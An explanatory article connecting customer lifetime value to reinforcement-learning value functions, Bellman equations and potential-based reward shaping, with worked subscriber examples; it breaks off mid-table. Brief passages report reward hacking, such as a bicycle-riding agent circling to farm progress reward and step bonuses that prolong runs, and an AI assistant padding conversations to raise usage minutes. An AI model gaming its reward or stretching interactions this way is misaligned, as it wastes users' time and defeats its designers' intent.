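# Stock objectives and flow objectives: when maximising lifetime value differs from maximising current returns

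## What are stocks, flows and value functions?

Stock objectives and flow objectives are two ways of scoring a decision whose consequences arrive over time. Under a flow objective, a decision-maker ranks actions by what each one brings in now, such as this month's profit or today's minutes of use. Under a stock objective, the decision-maker also counts the estimated worth of the situation each action leaves behind. The best-known commercial version is customer lifetime value, which is the worth today of all the money a firm expects to make from one customer. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, uses a very similar quantity called a value function. The two objectives often lead to the same action. When they differ, a firm that maximises current returns can report excellent quarterly results while damaging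 its relationships with the customers it depends on.

### Litres and litres per minute

Suppose a bathtub holds 80 litres at nine o'clock and the tap is adding 10 litres a minute. The 80 litres is a stock, a quantity that exists at a moment. The 10 litres a minute is a flow, a quantity measured per unit of time. Similarly, a firm might have a stock of 2,000 subscribers on the first of March and earn a margin of $20,000 a month from them, which is a flow. Margin here means what remains of the subscribers' payments after the direct cost of serving them. Sign-ups and cancellations are also flows, which increase and decrease the stock of subscribers.

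The Yale economist Irving Fisher illustrated the same distinction with a granary in *The Nature of Capital and Income* (1906). The wheat inside it at noon on January 1 is a stock, and the wheat that workers hoist into it during a week is a flow. He pointed out that one number is enough to specify a stock, but a flow needs two, an amount and a duration. Dividing the amount by the duration gives a rate.

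Leaving out the duration leads to errors, as an example from Fisher shows. The earlier economist MacCulloch had imagined a country with 2 million labourers that sets aside 10 million quarters of wheat for wages (a quarter is an old measure of grain). He concluded that each labourer's wage would be five quarters. Fisher asked whether this meant five quarters per hour, per day or per year. Dividing the stock of wheat by the number of labourers gives only each labourer's share of the stock, which is not a wage because it has no period of time.

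The same problem arises when comparing $10 a month with $90. We can't tell which is more without knowing how many months the $10 payments will last and how much a later dollar should count relative to an earlier one. Calculating a customer lifetime value means settling both points and adding up the weighted payments.

### Two things that go by the name of stock

"Stock" has two senses. Confusing them does more harm than confusing stocks with flows, because both senses refer to a quantity at a moment, so checking the units does not reveal the mistake.

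In one sense, a stock is a count. Fisher imagined an instantaneous photograph of all the wealth in a country. It would show bushels of wheat, gallons of oil and acres of land, which can't be added together because their units differ. He called these capital-goods. In the other sense, a stock is a valuation. If every item is given a dollar value, the values can be added, and Fisher called the total capital-value. Subscribers, the energy in a battery and a user's trust in a product are stocks in the first sense (trust is hard to measure, but there is some amount of it at any moment). What those subscribers or that trust will bring in later, expressed as a single sum today, is a stock in the second sense. Below, "stock" means the valuation unless the context is plainly about counting, and "state" means the countable thing.

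The number of items in a stock can stay the same while their value falls sharply. Fisher gives the example of the St. Louis World's Fair buildings, which cost $15 million to build and sold for $386,000 after the brief fair, though they had not crumbled. His other example is a small wooden bridge that loses its value as the opening of a better bridge nearby approaches, even though it is still sound. Similarly, a firm that replaces loyal customers with bargain-hunters who will leave next month reports the same number of subscribers, but its subscriber base is worth much less.

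The valuation still depends on the count, but Fisher and the economist Frank Fetter, who agreed on most other points, disputed how the two fit together. Fisher had defined capital as a stock of wealth and income as a flow of services. In *Economic Essays in Honor of John Bates Clark*, Fetter objected that this pairs two different kinds of thing. Services cannot accumulate, and only their present worth can exist at an instant. Fetter therefore argued that the idea of a fund as a valuation had become confused with the idea of a fund as a store of physical goods. In *The theory of interest*, Fisher granted that the goods concept would not serve for a theory of interest, but maintained that it was a step in forming the value concept. Fetter seems right that the important contrast is between future services and their worth today. Fisher seems right about the order of work, because an appraiser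 has to know that a house exists, and what condition it is in, before valuing its rent.

### Capital as discounted income

Fisher linked flows to valuations by arguing that a thing is worth the income people expect from it, discounted for delay. He started with the simplest case, a single payment. At 4 per cent interest, $100 today becomes $104 in a year, so a right to $104 a year from now is worth $100 today, and a right to $1 a year from now is worth 96.2 cents. A right to $1 two years from now is worth $1 divided by 1.04 twice, and a right to a series of payments is worth the sum of their discounted values.

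A house that yields $1,000 a year after expenses for fifty years will bring in $50,000. At 5 per cent interest it is worth about $18,300 now, because most of that money is many years away. Fisher's table also includes a colt that costs $20 more than it returns in its first year, then returns more than it costs for fourteen years. The colt is worth about $134 at the start, but a buyer who looked only at the first year's flow would turn it down even if it were free.

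To a speculator who buys vacant land only to resell it, the land's value seems to depend on its future price and not on income. Fisher answered that the future price is itself the next buyer's discounted expectation of income, and if the next buyer is also a speculator, the dependence on income moves one sale further on.

Fisher noted that German foresters already valued young woods with some precision by discounting the value of the lumber they would become. His contribution was to turn this method into the general theory of what capital is. Tobin, in *Commentary on Irving Fisher, The Nature of Capital and Income (1906)*, reports that Schumpeter counted the book among Fisher's three recognised contributions of the first rank to general theory. Fisher began by assuming that everyone knows future income with certainty, and left risk to a later chapter. But a customer may leave in any month,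 so applying the theory to customers requires averaging over what might happen.

### One subscriber

Suppose a subscriber brings the firm a margin of $10 a month. Each month the firm can either leave her alone or show her an offer, such as a price cut, that reduces that month's margin by $3 but makes her more likely to stay. Her retention rate, the probability that she stays from one period to the next, is 90 per cent without the offer and 95 per cent with it. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

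Reinforcement learning has a word for each piece of this, and the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets them out.

The **state** is the situation as the decision-maker knows it. For now there are two states, subscribed and gone. Sutton and Barto require that a state include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. If the firm knows only that a customer is subscribed, it treats a customer of ten years and a customer who complained yesterday as interchangeable. If their chances of leaving differ, the state should also include tenure and complaints, which is how stocks in the counting sense become part of the state.

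An **action** is whatever the decision-maker can choose in a state: make the offer or don't. The **reward**, written r, is the flow that the objective counts in one period. It is $10 in a month without the offer, $7 in a month with it, and nothing once she has gone. A **policy** is a rule that assigns an action to each state, such as "never make the offer" or "make it every month". (A policy can also assign probabilities, so that the firm makes the offer to a random half of its subscribers.)

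The **discount factor**, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each period of delay. With γ at 0.99 a month, $10 that arrives a year from now counts as about $8.86. Sutton and Barto call a decision-maker with a γ of 0 "myopic", because only the present reward counts. They also call γ the discount *rate*, but in finance the discount rate is a percentage, like the 4 per cent above. The conversion is γ = 1/(1 + rate), so 4 per cent a year corresponds to a yearly γ of 0.962, matching the 96.2 cents above. A high γ means patience, so a reader who mistakes it for a high financial discount rate, which means impatience, will draw the opposite conclusion.

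With these in hand, the **value function** takes one line:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

The value of state s under a fixed policy is the average total reward from s onward, with later rewards discounted. This period's reward counts in full, the next period's is multiplied by γ, the one after by γ², and so on. The E stands for expectation. Since the subscriber may leave early or late, we average the total over all possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability. The value depends on both the state and the policy, so the same subscriber has one value under "never make the offer" and another under "make it every month".

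Each r is a flow collected over one month, so it is an amount in dollars. Since γ has no units, V is also in dollars, not dollars per month. V is a stock in the valuation sense, the worth of a state at a given moment.

An example from Sutton and Barto shows the difference between state, reward and value. A robot collects empty cans in an office, and its state is the charge in its battery, high or low. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. Recharging gives no reward. The robot also gets no reward for having a high charge, but a high charge has more value than a low one because it lets the robot search without risking a rescue. Under a myopic objective, recharging never looks better than waiting for someone to bring a can, because its only benefit is the state it leads to.

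### Customer lifetime value

Marketing Dictionary's *Customer Lifetime Value* defines customer lifetime value (CLV) as the present value of the future cash flows attributed to the customer relationship. The CLVs of all a firm's customers add up to its customer equity. Customer profit, by contrast, is revenue less costs over a past period, so an accountant can report it from the books. CLV requires a forecast, which makes it much harder to quantify, according to the entry. But it gives the firm an upper limit on what it should spend to win a customer or to avoid losing one. The subscriber's $3 offer is spending to avoid losing a customer.

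Under the right assumptions, this definition is equivalent to the formula for V. *Measuring Customer Lifetime Value* (Singh and Jain, 2013) reviews the definitions published in the marketing literature and finds small but important differences in what they include in the sum. Dwyer's 1997 definition is expected benefits minus expected costs from now on, which leaves out the past, including whatever the firm spent to win the customer. Berger and Nasr's 1998 definition subtracts that spending too. The difference matters when a firm is deciding whether to advertise, but not when it is deciding what to do about an existing subscriber, because that money is already spent whichever action it picks.

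Word of mouth is a harder case. Most models count only the revenue from the customer herself, but Singh and Jain argue that her value should include the customers she brings in. This is a disagreement about the reward, as described above, and it can change decisions. An offer that doesn't pay for itself through her own subscription may well do so if she persuades friends to subscribe.

A subscription is also a convenient example because, as Singh and Jain stress, the firm finds out when a customer leaves, whereas a grocer does not. A shopper who hasn't come in for two months may have switched to a rival or may be on a long holiday, so the grocer has to estimate both whether the shopper is still a customer and what the shopper is worth.

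The developer of an AI assistant is like the subscription firm with its paying users and like the grocer with its free ones. It can judge a new version of the assistant by current returns, such as messages, minutes or this month's margin, or by the expected value of the relationship, which also includes what the user's trust and habits at the end of the session are likely to bring in later. Suppose one version stretches a simple question into a long conversation and another settles it in a single reply. The first version scores higher on minutes, but it may score lower on the value of the relationship if users notice that it wastes their time and gradually leave. To find out, the developer has to estimate the value of trust, which it can't measure directly. The resulting estimate would still be of the relationship's value to the developer, which is different from its value to the user.

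## Why is lifetime value a discounted sum of flows?

Customer lifetime value and the value function V are both sums of expected future payments, with later payments given less weight. They are equal because both satisfy the same equation, which relates a customer's value this month to her value next month. For a single kind of customer, one line of algebra solves this equation and gives the formula in marketing textbooks. When the firm can choose among actions, the same equation becomes the central one in reinforcement learning.

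### The geometric formula

Let m be the monthly margin from a subscriber and ρ her retention rate. She is a subscriber this month, so this month contributes m. She is still one next month with probability ρ, and a dollar next month counts as γ dollars now, so next month contributes γρm. To pay in the month after that she has to stay twice, and that month contributes (γρ)²m. Her value is

V = m + γρm + (γρ)²m + (γρ)³m + …

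Everything after the first term is the whole sum over again, multiplied by γρ. So V = m + γρV, and rearranging gives

V = m/(1 − γρ)

Marketing texts usually write this with an interest rate. They often call that rate r, which here means the reward, so call it i instead. Putting γ = 1/(1 + i) turns the result into

CLV = m(1 + i)/(1 + i − ρ)

Marketing Dictionary calculates that a customer is worth about 3.67 times her current yearly margin at 80 per cent yearly retention and 10 per cent interest. Many subscription firms use a cruder version, which divides margin by the churn rate (the share of customers who leave each period). This is the same formula with an interest rate of zero.

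In the earlier example, a price cut costs the firm $3 a month and raises retention from 90 to 95 per cent. With γ at 0.99, the subscriber is worth $91.74 if the firm never offers the cut and $117.65 if it offers the cut every month. The price cut therefore raises the stock by more than a quarter, even though it reduces every month's flow.

An offer that pays now and costs later is more dangerous, because the monthly figures make it look good. So from here on, take a subscriber who brings in $10 a month and stays with a probability of 95 per cent when the firm leaves her alone, with γ still at 0.99. She is worth 10/(1 − 0.9405) = $168.07. (Margin divided by churn would give $200.)

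All of this assumes that margin and retention stay constant. Studies disagree about whether margins rise the longer a customer stays, according to O'Reilly's *Estimating Customer Lifetime Value (CLV)*. Retention is the bigger problem. *Exploring the Distribution of Customer Lifetime Value (in Contractual Settings)* (Fader and Hardie, 2017) uses an example of 1,000 customers who each bring in $100 a year. In the four following years, 631, 468, 382 and 326 of them remain, so the yearly retention rate rises from 63 to 85 per cent.

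They calculate the value of a new customer in two ways, using a 10 per cent interest rate. First, they multiply $100 by the fraction of customers remaining each year and discount the results, which gives a total of $247.01 over five years. Then they group customers by how long they stay. 369 people stay one year and are worth $100 each, 163 stay two years and are worth $190.91 each, and so on. The average is again $247.01. McCarthy, Skiera and Fader make the same point about whole firms in *Linking the Value of Customers to Enterprise Value*. Investors usually add up revenue period by period and marketers customer by customer, but the totals agree if the forecasts are consistent.

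Fader and Hardie then fit a curve to the renewals and extend it past the fifth year, which raises the estimate to $362. Nearly a third of that comes from years outside the data. Putting the first year's 63.1 per cent into the geometric formula would give only about $235.

Retention can rise without any customer becoming more loyal, because the customers most likely to leave go first and those who remain were always more likely to stay. Using an average retention rate ignores this difference and can greatly understate lifetime value. If half the $10 subscribers stay with probability 92 per cent and half with probability 98 per cent, the average is still 95 per cent. But the two groups are worth $112 and $336, an average of $224, compared with the $168 calculated from the average retention rate. A firm that can tell the groups apart, even roughly, should treat them as different states.

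### Several customer states

Pfeifer and Carraway (2000), in *Modeling Customer Relationships as Markov Chains*, extend the calculation to any number of states. In a Markov chain, the chance of moving to each state next period depends only on the present state. The firm lists these chances in a matrix P, with one row for each state the customer may be in now and one column for each state she may be in next. It lists the reward in each state in a column r, and the unknown values in a column V. The single-customer equation V = m + γρV becomes

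V = r + γPV

Each row says that a state is worth its current reward plus the discounted average worth of the states that may follow. Moving the V terms to one side gives (I − γP)V = r, where I is the identity matrix (the matrix counterpart of the number 1), and so

V = (I − γP)⁻¹r

The inverse is the matrix version of dividing by 1 − γρ, and likewise expands into I + γP + γ²P² + …. Since Pᵗ contains the probabilities of being in each state t periods from now, V is still a discounted sum of expected flows. With only two states, subscribed and gone, the top row reduces to m/(1 − γρ).

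Pfeifer and Carraway's example is a mail-order customer, Jane Doe, whose state is the number of periods since she last bought. Each purchase brings in $40, and the firm spends $4 a period on marketing to her until she has gone four periods without buying. Her chance of buying again falls from 30 per cent just after a purchase to 20, 15 and finally 5 per cent. The interest rate is 20 per cent a period.

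| Jane's state | Reward this period | Value | Value if the firm gives up one period sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has just bought | $36 | $52.32 | $53.15 |
| One period without buying | −$4 | $5.55 | $6.62 |
| Two periods without buying | −$4 | $1.25 | $2.64 |
| Three periods without buying | −$4 | −$1.82 | $0 |
| Former customer | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The middle three states have the same flow, a loss of $4, but quite different values. In the last of them, the 5 per cent chance of winning Jane back isn't worth the cost of the marketing, so the firm does better to stop marketing to her there. Stopping sooner adds $0.83 to Jane's value when she has just bought, even though the firm does nothing differently for at least three periods.

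### Choosing the action

To decide whether to stop, we had to compare two policies. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, builds that comparison into the recursion. Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s now and choosing well afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over the available actions

The sum is over every possible next state s′. The action affects both the current reward and the probabilities of the next state. A current-flow objective ranks actions by r(s, a) alone, while a stock objective ranks them by Q.

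Suppose the firm can push a paid extra on the $168.07 subscriber. This adds $5 to this month's margin, but the hard sell irritates her and lowers her chance of staying from 95 to 90 per cent for this month only. If the firm leaves her alone, Q is 10 + 0.99 × 0.95 × 168.07 = $168.07. If it makes the offer, Q is 15 + 0.99 × 0.90 × 168.07 = $164.75. The offer gains $5 now but loses 0.99 × 0.05 × 168.07 = $8.32 in expected future value. A manager who maximises the subscriber's lifetime value therefore declines to make the offer, while one paid on this month's margin makes it. Since departing from "never make the offer" for one month doesn't raise her value, departing from it for longer doesn't either, so $168.07 is her value under the best policy.

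When there are more states, Pfeifer and Carraway use policy improvement. They calculate V for the current policy, switch each state to whichever action is best given those values, and repeat until nothing changes. Their example is a catalogue firm with 121 customer states, defined by how many catalogues ago a customer last bought and how many times she has bought in total. A purchase brings in $60, and the cost of each mailing has just risen from $1 to $2. The firm has been mailing everyone until 24 catalogues pass without an order. At the new mailing cost, this policy makes a new customer worth $69.47, including her first $60. Three rounds of improvement raise this to $74.52. Under the best policy, the firm stops mailing one-time buyers after 9 catalogues without an order and customers with five or more purchases after 17.

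A firm using a current-flow rule, which sends a catalogue only if the expected sale covers the cost of that mailing, would stop earlier. The purchase probabilities in the paper imply that it would drop one-time buyers after 6 catalogues and its most frequent buyers after 10. Further mailings lose money on their own, but a customer who responds becomes an active buyer again, and her later orders make up for the loss. Pfeifer and Carraway assume that the mailing schedule doesn't affect how customers behave. They caution that this may hold in the short run but not once people learn when to expect a catalogue.

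### Learning lifetime value from records

If there are too many states to list, the firm can estimate Q directly, without estimating P. Tkachenko (2015), in *Autonomous CRM Control via CLV Approximation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used Q-learning to train a neural network to do this. The program goes through records of what the firm did, what it received and what state the customer was in afterwards. For each record, it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) a little towards the reward received plus γ times the highest Q in the next state. Tkachenko observes that when the reward is money, the resulting Q is the customer's expected lifetime value from now on, given today's action and the best actions later.

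Tkachenko's data came from a 1998 data-mining competition and covered 95,412 donors to a charity over 23 mailing periods. The network received five numbers about each donor: how recently, how often and how much she had given, and how recently and how often the charity had written to her. It chose one of eleven kinds of mailing or no mailing. Tkachenko then compared the occasions when the charity had happened to do what the network recommended with those when it had done something else. Donors responded 30.9 per cent of the time in the first group and 11.8 per cent in the second. They gave an average of $4.90 in the first group, $1.60 in the second and $1.80 over all the records.

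These figures are poor evidence that the network had learned lifetime value. *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2015), which used the same data, calls the comparison "fundamentally flawed". The comparison scores a policy by the immediate donation, which is the current flow, although the network is meant to take later donations into account. It also confuses correlation with causation, since a program could get an excellent score by agreeing with the charity's choice only when the donor was generous, without improving any mailing. Li and colleagues also found that the charity seemed to have sent everyone the same mailing in each period. If so, the records provide very little evidence of what a different mailing would have done.

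They built a simulator from the data instead and let competing programs choose mailings in it. A network that remembered each donor's history and chose the mailing with the best immediate return collected $9.03 per step on average. A similar network that maximised long-run return collected $9.39, about 4 per cent more, and the best of their combined designs collected $9.66. But when they trained the programs on the mailings the charity had actually sent, the long-run learners did worse than the short-run ones. The simulator was built from those same records, so its results for untried mailings are somewhat suspect. Q is still lifetime value by definition if the reward is the firm's cash flow, but whether a trained network's output is close to Q is an empirical question, and the evidence here is weak.

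### The customer as an asset

The recursion also has a reading familiar from finance, in which the subscriber is something the firm owns, like a house it rents out. An owner who could earn interest elsewhere needs the house to return at least as much, through rent and any change in its price. If the flow arrives at the end of each period, V = (r + E[V′])/(1 + i), where V′ is next period's value. Multiplying out gives

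iV = r + (E[V′] − V)

The required return on the stock equals the current flow plus the expected change in the stock. Because the subscriber pays at the start of the month, the firm needs this return only on V − r, the value still to come after her payment.

A γ of 0.99 corresponds to interest of about 1.01 per cent a month. The customer is worth $158.07 after this month's payment, so the required return is $1.60. The flow is $10, but there is a 5 per cent chance that she leaves and $168.07 of value is lost, which makes the expected loss $8.40. Subtracting that loss from the flow leaves the required $1.60. Most of her $10 therefore only offsets the expected loss of value, and less than a sixth of it is a return in the owner's sense.

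In a month with the offer, the flow rises to $15, the firm's best monthly margin, but the expected loss of stock doubles to $16.81. The firm is therefore $1.81 worse off.

A report of monthly profit includes the $15 and leaves out the $16.81. McCarthy and colleagues describe the same problem across a whole firm. A retailer's revenue may keep growing while the share of new customers who buy again within a year falls from 40 to 30 per cent, because longer-standing, more loyal customers are still spending. By the time revenue falls, the firm has been acquiring less loyal customers for a while. The firm can correct for this by adding the change in the stock to the reward, but unless it does so carefully, it can count the same money twice.

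### Conditions for equality

Lifetime value equals the value function when both are expected sums that use the same reward, discounting and assumed policy. In practice, people often break one of these conditions without noticing.

The reward is the easiest part to get wrong, since the same name can refer to different quantities. McCarthy and colleagues note that Warby Parker and Allbirds both reported a "contribution margin", but only one of them subtracted the costs of running its shops. A program trained on minutes of use also has a value function, but its value is a discounted number of minutes. Converting that into lifetime value requires knowing what a minute is worth to the firm, which may differ from one user to the next.

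The discount rate has to match the length of the period. Marketing Dictionary converts a 15 per cent yearly rate to about 7.24 per cent per half-year, not 7.5. Engineers often choose the discount factor γ to make training stable, without considering interest rates. Tkachenko set it at 0.9 per mailing period, which is equivalent to 11 per cent interest per period, so his Q is a lifetime value only for a charity that discounts future donations at that rate.

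The subscriber's lifetime value depends on the assumed policy. It is $168.07 if the firm never makes the offer and $137.61 if it makes the offer every month, so a forecast based on one policy can mislead a firm that follows another.

Breaking the condition about expectations changes the calculated value. The subscriber stays for 20 months on average, but valuing her as a certain payment of $10 a month for 20 months gives $182.09, which is $14 too much. Discounting makes late months worth less than early ones, so the firm loses more when she leaves early than it gains when she stays longer than average. Pension actuaries know this mistake well. An item published by the Society of Actuaries (1984) uses American life tables to compare payments for a person's expected lifetime with payments for as long as the person actually lives. The two values agree when interest is zero, but at ordinary interest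 rates, using the expected lifetime overstates the value.

Using the average retention rate understates the value, and using the average lifetime overstates it. Calculating the value for each possibility first and then averaging avoids both errors. A firm may also care about something other than the average. In Fader and Hardie's group, about 37 per cent of customers are worth $100 and nobody is worth exactly $362, so a lender who needs to know how bad things could get will want the whole distribution. A firm can sensibly rank its actions by the chance of a bad year, but it is then no longer maximising V.

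### Money already spent

Some definitions of lifetime value subtract what the firm spent to win the customer. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Should You Calculate Customer Lifetime Value?* argues against this, because it can make a highly profitable customer look no better than a mediocre one who was cheap to acquire. Most marketers surveyed for the article thought that two customers with the same future value have the same lifetime value, which is false if acquisition cost is subtracted. McCarthy and colleagues subtract that cost for customers the firm has yet to win, and use a separate term, residual lifetime value, for those it already has. The disagreement is mostly about names, since both sides leave past spending out of decisions about existing customers.

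In the Bellman equation, subtracting an amount that is the same under every action doesn't change which action is best. Suppose the firm subtracts the $60 it spent to acquire the subscriber. The value of making the offer falls from $164.75 to $104.75, and the value of leaving her alone falls from $168.07 to $108.07. Leaving her alone is still worth $3.32 more.

Before the firm has spent the money to win a customer, that cost depends on the firm's action, so it belongs in the reward. Pfeifer and Carraway include it by adding a state for prospects. If approaching a prospect has a 10 per cent chance of winning a subscriber who starts next month and is then worth $168.07, the firm should pay up to 0.99 × 0.10 × 168.07 = $16.64 for the approach.

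Subtracting the sunk cost misleads the firm when it compares customers. Suppose one customer cost $20 to win and will bring in $168, while another cost $150 and will bring in $250. Net of acquisition cost, they are worth $148 and $100. If both threaten to leave and the support team has time to call only one, a team using the net figures would call the first, even though losing the second would cost the firm $82 more.

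## Which ways of rewarding a stock are equivalent to rewarding flows?

Subtracting a sunk cost doesn't change which action is best, and neither do many other adjustments, including some that change the reward in every period. These adjustments matter to anyone who has to turn lifetime value into a monthly score, such as a firm setting a manager's bonus or an engineer writing the reward for a learning program. One way to account for the damage done by a hard sell is to add the subscriber's value to the monthly margin, but some ways of adding it change the objective.

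We write Φ (the Greek letter phi) for the stock that goes into the score. Φ is a potential function, which is any rule that assigns a number to each state. The numbers could be the firm's best forecasts of lifetime value, or they could be made up, such as $50 for a subscriber and $0 for a former subscriber. As before, s is the state at the start of the month and s′ is the state at the start of the next.

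The test case is still the subscriber worth $168.07 and the paid extra, which brings in $5 this month but reduces expected future value by $8.32. A good score should lead the firm to decline this offer and accept a similar one that brings in more than $8.32.

### Flow plus the discounted change

One way to write the score is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The manager gets credit for the month's margin and for the discounted stock at the end of the month, and pays for the stock at the beginning. To find what this adds up to, leave out r for the moment, write s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on for the states in successive months, and discount each month's addition back to today:

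Month 0: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

Month 1: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

Month 2: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Each month's closing stock cancels the next month's opening stock, which mathematicians call telescoping. After T months, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains of the stock terms. If Φ is bounded (its size never exceeds some fixed limit), the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, because γᵀ does. The total score is therefore the discounted sum of the flows minus Φ(s₀). The firm's choices can't affect its starting state, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy and subtracting it doesn't change their ranking.

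Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999, and reinforcement learning researchers call the method potential shaping. The notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) trace a similar result to Porteus in 1975, who called it the transformation method. The notes also point out that shaping preserves the gaps in value between policies, so a policy that falls $3.32 short of the best one before shaping still does afterwards.

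With the made-up Φ of $50, the value of leaving the subscriber alone falls from $168.07 to $118.07, and the value of making the offer falls from $164.75 to $114.75. Leaving her alone is still better by $3.32, even though $50 is less than a third of what she is worth.

The guarantee covers only the discounted total, so a single month's score can still mislead. With Φ at $50, this month's expected score is $7.03 if the firm leaves her alone and $9.55 if it makes the offer, so a manager who looks only at this month will make the offer. Once Φ exceeds about $101, the same manager will leave her alone, because the expected loss of stock, 0.99 × 0.05 × Φ, is then larger than the $5 gain.

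Charging for the opening stock also stops a manager from earning the same gain repeatedly. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a program that Randløv and Alstrøm trained to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for progress, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly without reaching the goal. Similarly, a firm that paid its staff $50 for every customer they won back, but deducted nothing for every customer they lost, would encourage them to let customers lapse and then win them back. Under potential shaping, a customer who leaves and returns adds exactly as much stock reward as one who stayed throughout.

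### What the converse establishes

Ng and colleagues also proved that, if we know nothing about how one state leads to another, potential shaping is the only addition to the reward that is certain to preserve the best policies. Any other addition changes the best policy under some combination of reward and transition probabilities, though it may do no harm in a particular case. With two of the faulty scores below, the firm still correctly declines the $5 offer and makes the wrong choice only on more profitable offers.

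The original proof assumes that any state might follow any other, which is rarely true of customers. A subscriber in her sixtieth month can't be in her second a month later. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) proved the converse under a much weaker condition. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a problem with states, actions and rewards of the kind used here.) They require only that, wherever two different states might come next, two different actions could lead to them. A firm that knows how tenure works, but not how customers respond to offers, meets this condition.

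For a firm that knows the transition probabilities, *STARC* (2023) gives an exact condition for two rewards to rank all policies alike. It must be possible to turn one into the other by some combination of potential shaping, multiplying by a positive constant, and moving reward between possible next states without changing its average. For example, the firm could move reward between next states by replacing the subscriber's $10 with $10.53 that counts only if she stays, since she stays 95 per cent of the time when the firm leaves her alone.

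Other additions are safe if they have a special structure. Bahrpeyma describes a method by Forbes and colleagues that gives the program a bonus and later subtracts all of it, with interest at the discount rate, before the episode ends. The bonus can then depend on the whole history, not just the current state.

### The discounted change alone

Suppose the firm drops the margin from the score and rewards only growth in customer value:

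γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

By the telescoping argument above, the total over an infinite horizon is −Φ(s₀), whatever the firm does. With Φ at $168.07, every policy scores −$168.07, including one that drives the subscriber away today. The manager loses the whole amount immediately if she leaves at once and loses it gradually if she stays, because each month's reward is then 0.99 × $168.07 − $168.07, or about −$1.68. Maximising this score therefore gives no basis for choosing one action over another.

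If the scheme stops after T months, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains, and the manager's total reward depends on the policy only through the final stock. Over a year, the expected discounted final stock is $80.50 if the firm never makes the offer and $42.07 if it makes the offer every month, so the manager correctly decides against it. But the manager would also refund the subscriber's entire $10 every month for a tiny improvement in retention, because monthly margins no longer count towards the reward.

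### The change without discounting

A company report would normally give the plain change in value, closing stock minus opening stock. This leaves γ out:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets adds up to a constant, as before. The rest is a payment every month for the level of the stock, and the total is

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

With γ at 0.99, the manager receives 1 per cent of the stock every month, which is $1.68 for each remaining subscriber with Φ at $168.07.

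If the firm adds this undiscounted change to the monthly margin, it counts some of the future twice, because the stock already contains the later margins. In the example, the apparent cost of the offer rises from $8.32 to $9.73. The firm still correctly declines the offer that brings in $5, but it also wrongly declines one that brings in $9. The error is easy to overlook because it disappears when the firm doesn't discount (γ = 1).

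Engineers also leave out γ. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines rewards generated by language models, acknowledges that these rewards don't enforce the discount correction and may include other terms, such as penalties for stagnation. They therefore aren't guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

### Paying for the level of value

A larger error comes from paying the manager each month in proportion to what the subscriber is worth at the time, because this adds up successive valuations of the same subscriber. Ranking today's actions by lifetime value, as a stock objective does, is not a mistake.

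This month's valuation contains r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Next month's contains r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, and counts at a weight of γ because it comes a month later. Adding all the valuations gives

r₀ + 2γr₁ + 3γ²r₂ + 4γ³r₃ + …

A flow that arrives n months from now appears in every valuation from today until it arrives, so its weight is (n + 1)γⁿ, compared with γⁿ in lifetime value. With γ at 0.99, this weight rises for about eight years. A dollar that arrives 98 months from now counts 37 times as much as a dollar today, whereas in lifetime value it would count for 37 cents.

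The offer lowers the subscriber's chance of staying by 5 percentage points, so its cost under this score is

0.05 × 10 × (2γ + 3γ²ρ + 4γ³ρ² + …)

where ρ is her usual retention rate of 95 per cent. This comes to about $148, compared with a true cost of $8.32. The manager would turn down an offer that brought in $100 this month.

The manager would also put off collecting money. Suppose a customer can pay $10 now or $6 next month. The later payment adds $5.94 to today's valuation and $6 to next month's, which is worth another $5.94 today. The total of $11.88 is more than $10, so the manager waits and the firm collects 40 per cent less. If the same choice comes up next month, the manager will wait again.

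Learning programs have a similar incentive. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* warns that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer runs or delay the end of a task. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone doesn't accumulate, but it can still change which course of action scores best.

### A potential equal to the best attainable value

In potential shaping, any bounded Φ preserves the ranking of policies over the long run. One choice also makes every single month's score reliable. Let Φ be V, the value of each state when the firm acts as well as possible from then on. The expected score for an action is then

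r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

By definition, V(s) is the largest Q(s, a), so the best action scores zero and every worse action scores less. Leaving the subscriber alone scores $0 and making the offer scores −$3.32. A manager who cares only about this month's score now makes the right decision, because the valuation already includes all later consequences. *Reward Shaping* states the equivalent result that, with this potential, the value function of the modified problem is zero in every state.

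Anyone who can calculate this Φ has already solved the problem, but a good guess may be enough. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example with a short row of states and a discount factor of 0.9. With half that discount factor, the program becomes myopic and misses the best policy. Adding an estimate of the next state's value can correct this, depending on where the estimate comes from. Estimates from a policy that moves at random let the program reach the best attainable value with the halved discount factor, while estimates from the myopic policy introduce a large bias. The random policy earns less from the starting state, but its values follow the same trend across states as the best values. To rank actions correctly, an estimate needs to get the differences between states right, and its overall level matters much less.

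The table compares the five scores. The last column shows how much the offer must bring in this month for a manager maximising that score to make it. These amounts assume that Φ is $168.07 for a subscriber and zero for a former subscriber.

| Monthly score | What the discounted total comes to | Gain needed to make the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Flow plus discounted change: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Lifetime value minus the constant Φ(s₀) | $8.32 |
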